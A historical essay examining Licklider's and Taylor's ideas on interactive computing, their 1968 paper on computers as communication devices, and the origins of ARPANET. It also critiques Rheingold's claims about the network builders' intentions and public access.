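Licklider and the AI researchers differed over what interactive computing was for. He told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy tended to see it as a convenient way to write AI programs. He expected a considerable interval between people thinking on their own and "machines taking over", and thought that working with computers would be essential during it. "Man-Computer Symbiosis" had taken this position in 1960, and he kept to it at ARPA, where he funded both the partnership between people and computers and research that might eventually end that partnership.

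Sutherland said so more bluntly in February 1965, less than a year after he began running IPTO. At a symposium in Los Angeles, he described a laboratory in which a mathematician proves theorems with a computer's help, and said it would be "useless" if a machine could prove new theorems alone. He predicted that in the distant future, interest would shift from systems that join a person and a machine to computers that sense the world and act on it directly, with people as part of that world rather than partners in the system.

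Licklider chose Sutherland as IPTO's second director partly because he considered him "a true believer in the things I was a believer in". Both men believed in interactive computing, and Sutherland made graphics a firm part of IPTO's program. But Sutherland did not think that partnership with people was the lasting purpose of computers, which makes it hard to treat IPTO as devoted to Rheingold's ideal.

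### Military and social aims

Rheingold describes how Sputnik, SAGE and Ruina's interest in command and control lay behind the funding, but he presents them mainly as the circumstances that let Licklider pursue something larger. Hauben goes further in *The Vision of Interactive Computing And the Future*, reporting that many participants told Charles Babbage Institute interviewers that ARPA's money under Licklider was meant to help society in general and the military only secondarily.

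Other historians give defense more weight. Roy Rosenzweig compares several of their books in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers* (1998). Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, who wrote a history of IPTO, quote Licklider telling another military official that ARPA should fund only research with a good prospect of solving the Defense Department's problems. Paul Edwards argues that military aims pushed computing in particular directions, and he rejects the idea that the funders were disinterested. Rosenzweig objects that Edwards never makes clear how computers would have turned out without military influence.

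Interested parties funded or supplied some of this evidence. Norberg and O'Neill's book grew out of a Defense Department contract, which also paid for interviews in the series that Hauben relies on. People who had received ARPA's money had reason to remember it as money for science, while Licklider had reason to stress military needs when writing to a military official.

Licklider's later recollections suggest that he meant what he said about defense. In an interview that Russell quotes, he said he had not used the military merely to pay for research, because "they really needed it and they were good guys". Russell argues that scientists and officials in these years broadly agreed that research served both knowledge and national security, so Licklider did not have to choose between them.

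That agreement was easiest to maintain while the work stayed broad. A time-sharing system could serve a general, a banker or a chemist. Licklider said that in a narrower project such as speech recognition, a scientist would want a machine that followed continuous speech, while an intelligence officer might want one that picked out a few critical words. He felt little pressure to make a military case for anything during his two years at ARPA, but he thought he would have had to be specific if he had stayed longer.

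## The 1968 paper on computers as a means of communication

By 1968 Licklider was back at MIT and Taylor was running IPTO. That April they published "The Computer as a Communication Device", which Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprints beside "Man-Computer Symbiosis". While the 1960 paper was about one person working with a machine, the new article was about groups of people using a computer to think together. They began by predicting that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face.

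Rheingold discusses the article at length in his tenth chapter, which is mainly about Taylor, ARPANET and PARC. He thinks its most radical proposal is that a new kind of computer system could create a community. He also notes, correctly, that the article starts with what people do when they communicate and only then turns to what sort of machine would help.

### Comparing mental models

Licklider and Taylor define communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build, maintain and use a model together. Each person has a mental model of the subject, a working picture of how its parts fit together and what will happen next. Licklider and Taylor object to the communications engineer's view that communicating means moving information from one point to another, because two tape recorders could do that by playing to each other and recording the sound. People also have to do something with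 the information they receive.

Licklider and Taylor say the easiest and most frequent kind of communication is between people whose models have the same structure and differ only in a number. For example, two engineers may disagree about when a project will finish because one allows three weeks for testing and the other allows five. They only have to settle the number. If one engineer thinks the date depends on testing and the other thinks it depends on a late supplier, at least one of them has to rebuild the model.

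The engineers may not realize which kind of disagreement they have, because neither can see into the other's head. A mental model also keeps changing, cannot repeat a calculation exactly, and "serves its owner's hopes more faithfully than it serves reason". People therefore put their models where others can see them, in an outline or a flow diagram. This lets them point, sketch and object, when they would otherwise "merely make speeches at each other". Licklider and Taylor suspected that telephone conferences disappoint people because the callers lack a shared model, not because they cannot see one another's faces. They posed this as a question and cited no study.

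A programmed computer, unlike a diagram on paper, lets people change an assumption and watch the results change. The engineers could enter the testing time and the supplier's delay, see which one holds up the project, and then try other figures. Groups therefore needed a medium that everyone could alter and experiment with.

Rheingold explains this argument clearly, and he adds speech, writing and numbers as earlier ways of making models public. But he also counts the telephone as "a potent new modeling medium", although "The Computer as a Communication Device" criticizes the telephone for giving callers no way to show each other their models.

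### The meeting on Engelbart's system

The authors' main example was a progress review that Engelbart had organized at SRI for one of his projects. The tables formed a square with five places on a side. Six television monitors in the middle showed text from a computer elsewhere in the building. Anyone could reach a mouse and move a pointer that everyone else could see.

Each speaker's prepared outline appeared on the monitors during the talk. Many of its lines named files that the speaker could open, because the project's members had kept their work in the computer from the start. The speaker could open the file behind a figure if someone doubted it, or go back to a broader view if someone asked how the figure affected the rest of the project.

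Licklider and Taylor estimated that the group did in two days "what normally might have taken a week". Nobody held the same review without the computer or checked how much the participants had understood. The estimate also left out the work of putting everything into the files beforehand, and Taylor's office was paying for Engelbart's research.

The meeting also did not test the article's opening prediction. Everyone was in the same room and could talk, gesture and watch the others' reactions, so the computer was an addition to a face-to-face meeting. Licklider and Taylor asserted that the participants could have communicated just as well from thousands of miles away. The meeting is stronger evidence that shared files and a shared screen are useful than that people can do without meeting in person.

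Rheingold repeats the two-day figure as an estimate, but he describes participants looking through a speaker's files during the talk, which the system did not yet allow. Licklider and Taylor wrote that a "future version" would let people do this, each on a separate screen.

Rheingold also says Licklider and Taylor were applying the network idea to civilians' everyday communications, not to weapons research. That is true of most of the article, but they also discussed governments facing an "uncooperative opponent". In recent international crises, they wrote, leaders could consider at most a few dozen alternatives before they had to act, and faster modeling might let them consider more.

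### The cost and the forecast

Licklider and Taylor wanted to connect people in different places because few people can contribute to any given hard problem. If an organization gathers them in one place, they may not work well as a team, and there will not be enough senior jobs for all of them. If they stay apart, each builds a separate empire, and their mental models diverge between meetings until "it may take a year to do a week's communicating".

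"The Computer as a Communication Device" estimated the cost of connecting people by computer at just under $11 an hour per person. That covered $5 for processing, $3 for transmission, $1 each for the console and software, and 70 cents for storage. The estimate assumed that each person used the console and personal files for 160 hours a month. At a quarter of that use, the console and storage would cost four times as much per hour, raising the total to about $16. A day trip from Boston to Washington also cost $16 for each hour spent there. Fares were $64, and four hours of travel time at $16 an hour added another $64, for a total of $128 for eight hours in Washington.

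The authors expected processing costs to halve every two years, which would bring the $5 down to about 63 cents in six years. Transmission costs were falling much more slowly and would then be the largest expense. They called this the "strongest damper" on their hopes for useful networks in the near future.

"The Computer as a Communication Device" predicted online communities "not of common location, but of common interest". People would link their files instead of sending letters, and would rarely travel only for business. Each person would have an OLIVER, a set of programs named after Oliver Selfridge, the computer scientist who had the idea. To take care of minor matters, it would keep a record of what its owner read and bought, who the owner's friends were, and whose requests came first.

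This article supports Rheingold's ideal of partnership better than the 1960 paper does. Licklider and Taylor expected the programs on the network to be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive", and they set no date after which machines would do most of the thinking alone. The computer's main job was to connect people, and a more capable machine would not make that job unnecessary. But this was a forecast, and they did not argue that programs had to stay that way.

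Their forecast of happier lives and more rewarding work applied to everyone "who can afford a console". They concluded that the effect on society would depend mainly on whether being online was "a privilege or a right". If only a favored group got access, the network might widen existing differences in intellectual opportunity. If the network did for education what some people hoped, the benefit would be "beyond measure". They ended by joking that unemployment would disappear because the whole world would be busy debugging software.

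### From the 1963 memo to ARPANET

ARPA was already planning a network of 14 computers when the article appeared. Rheingold traces the network to one of Licklider's "1966 papers", in which Taylor found the phrase "intergalactic network". Licklider had used the phrase three years earlier, in *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (1963), which he sent to the researchers he was funding. He was then in his first term at IPTO, and none of the big time-sharing systems he was funding there had come into use.

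The memo is mostly about sharing programs among computers that work differently. In Licklider's example, a researcher at SDC in Santa Monica wants to fit curves to the results of a listening experiment but lacks a good program for drawing graphs. He searches his own computer and then those at other centers, and finds one on a disk in Berkeley. It is written in FORTRAN and his own programs are in JOVIAL, so the two systems need a way to work together. Licklider compared this to the science fiction problem of starting a conversation between beings with nothing in common.

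The idea of a network as a place where people meet is central to the 1968 article but missing from the memo, in which Licklider's researcher borrows other people's programs without ever communicating with those people. Licklider thought most of the computers would operate together only "on rare occasions". He told his readers that the military greatly needed solutions to these problems, and he hoped their own research would produce them.

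Taylor probably contributed much of that idea. He told The Almanac (2000) that he had watched the users of time-sharing systems become communities of people who knew each other only through computers. He also told Rheingold that people had discovered electronic mail while working out how to share files, and that nobody had planned it.

By early 1966 Taylor had three terminals in his office because he needed access to three computers. In an interview printed in History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET*, he said he was "taking off from" Licklider's phrase when he decided to connect the communities. He told ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, that a network would let experts in California and Massachusetts work together. He added that it might keep working when parts failed, which would interest the Defense Department. Taylor recalled that Herzfeld took about 15 minutes to give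 him roughly $1 million from another project.

Taylor wanted Larry Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory to run the project, but Roberts repeatedly refused. ARPA paid for about half of the laboratory's work, so Taylor had Herzfeld call its director, and Roberts accepted about a month later. Many of the research centers were reluctant too, because they did not want outsiders using their computers.

Roberts had to decide how to connect the machines. A separate line between every pair would take 91 lines for 14 computers and 4,950 for 100. A large central switch would need far fewer lines, but many short messages would overload it. Taylor recalled that Roberts at first favored a large central machine to control the network. Living Internet's *IMP* describes a different plan, in which each site would write the software to connect its own computer. This plan alarmed the researchers because they had so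 many kinds of computers.

Wesley Clark, the designer of the TX-2, suggested putting a small computer at each site to handle the messages. These machines would all be alike, so each site would only have to connect its own large computer to the small one beside it. The 1968 article does not name Clark, but Rheingold credits him and says he made the proposal on the way to Dulles Airport after a meeting in 1966. History of Information's *Wesley Clark Suggests the Use of Interface Message Processors on ARPANET* places the meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in April 1967, which makes a ride to Dulles very unlikely. The British computer scientist Donald Davies had thought of a similar interface computer in 1966.

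In the design Roberts adopted, a large computer passes a message to a small one, called an interface message processor. The processor cuts the message into packets of around a thousand bits and adds information for detecting errors. It sends each packet to a neighboring processor, which stores it briefly and forwards it. When the packets reach their destination, the processor there reassembles the message for that site's large computer.

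Roberts presented his plans at a conference in October 1967 and proposed lines carrying 2,400 bits a second. Davies's group had a paper there describing much faster lines. At 2,400 bits a second, a thousand-bit packet takes 0.42 seconds to cross one line. Crossing three lines takes 1.25 seconds if each processor waits for the whole packet, which is too slow for interactive computing. At 50,000 bits a second, the speed Roberts then chose, the same trip takes 0.06 seconds. Roberts also took the word "packet" from Davies, and started his routing design from work by Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation. Rheingold doesn't mention Davies or Baran in his chapter, and says that packet switching was developed during the creation of ARPANET.

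### What Licklider can take credit for

Unlike the four-level network Licklider had planned in *Libraries of the Future*, ARPANET had no top level, and no single computer directed the traffic. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, because ARPANET connected the same kind of large time-sharing machines that Licklider had been funding. In the memo he had also imagined independent centers requesting programs from one another, and had left open how they would control the network.

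The best evidence for Licklider's influence comes from Roberts. In November 1964, after Licklider had left ARPA, the two men traveled by train with other researchers to a conference in Virginia. Roberts recalled in History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network* that he had no strong direction at the time. Licklider argued for his network, and after their discussions Roberts concluded that he should work on communication between computers. His testimony carries some weight because he could have claimed the idea for himself.

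Licklider claimed less, calling the phrase "intentionally grandiloquent" and saying that he had not expected to build the network soon because getting time-sharing to work took all the effort his office could manage. He deserves credit for the goal, for persuading Roberts of its importance, and for funding many of the systems that the network would connect. Taylor started the project, and the design came from Roberts, Clark, Davies and Baran. Licklider helped again as head of Project MAC, where he told his unenthusiastic staff to expect the network to take at least a tenth of their effort.

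### The makers' intentions

In *Visionaries and Convergences*, the third chapter of *The Virtual Community* (1993), Rheingold retold this history for a political purpose. The US government was handing the internet over to private companies. IBM and MCI were already managing its main backbone, and early in 1993 the National Science Foundation gave AT&T and two other firms contracts for administrative services. Rheingold feared that high prices would keep ordinary people out. He argued that nobody could plan the network's future intelligently without "paying attention to the intentions of those who originated it", and he quoted Licklider and Taylor on whether being online would be a privilege or a right.

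In that passage, Licklider and Taylor asked whether access would be a right and explained what might follow either way, but they did not state an intention to provide it to everyone or say who should pay for it. People involved in the network also had other aims. Baran was trying to keep military communications working during a nuclear war, and Taylor had mentioned the Defense Department's needs when he asked for money.

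Rheingold's chapter, subtitled "The Accidental History of the Net", contains much of the evidence against his argument. He describes packet switching as a technology that came to be used for more than its inventors intended. He also says that ARPA researchers used the network to discuss science fiction on a mailing list called SF-LOVERS. Some people tried to suppress the list, but ARPA's managers let it continue, which they could not have done if the original purpose had been binding.

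The builders' intentions can still be useful evidence. Rheingold writes that the people who built the early systems also used them, and so avoided features that would take power away from individual users. Someone redesigning the network would want to know that before removing a protection whose purpose was no longer obvious, but would not be obliged to repeat the builders' choices.

Rheingold made a stronger argument in the same chapter, and its importance doesn't depend on Licklider and Taylor having thought about access. The public had paid for the technology through taxes, so he asked whether companies should be free to charge the public whatever they liked to use it. He also asked what would happen to small firms if the companies that owned the lines also sold services over them.

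### Who can join

Licklider was still thinking about access when Rheingold interviewed him in 1983. He expected a larger community to improve the network faster because more people would suggest ideas. But he did not know how large it would become, and asked, "What proportion of the total population will be able to join that community?" Rheingold thought Licklider was wondering whether a small group would keep the new medium to itself and gain power over everyone else, or whether the medium would belong to the whole culture, as literacy does.

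The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three-quarters of the world's population, were online in 2025 and about 2.2 billion were still offline. The online figure includes everyone who had used the internet for any purpose in the previous three months.

Rheingold later came to think that access was not enough without skill. In *Net Smart* (2012), he argued that people also have to learn to manage their attention, judge whether what they read is true, and participate and work with others online.
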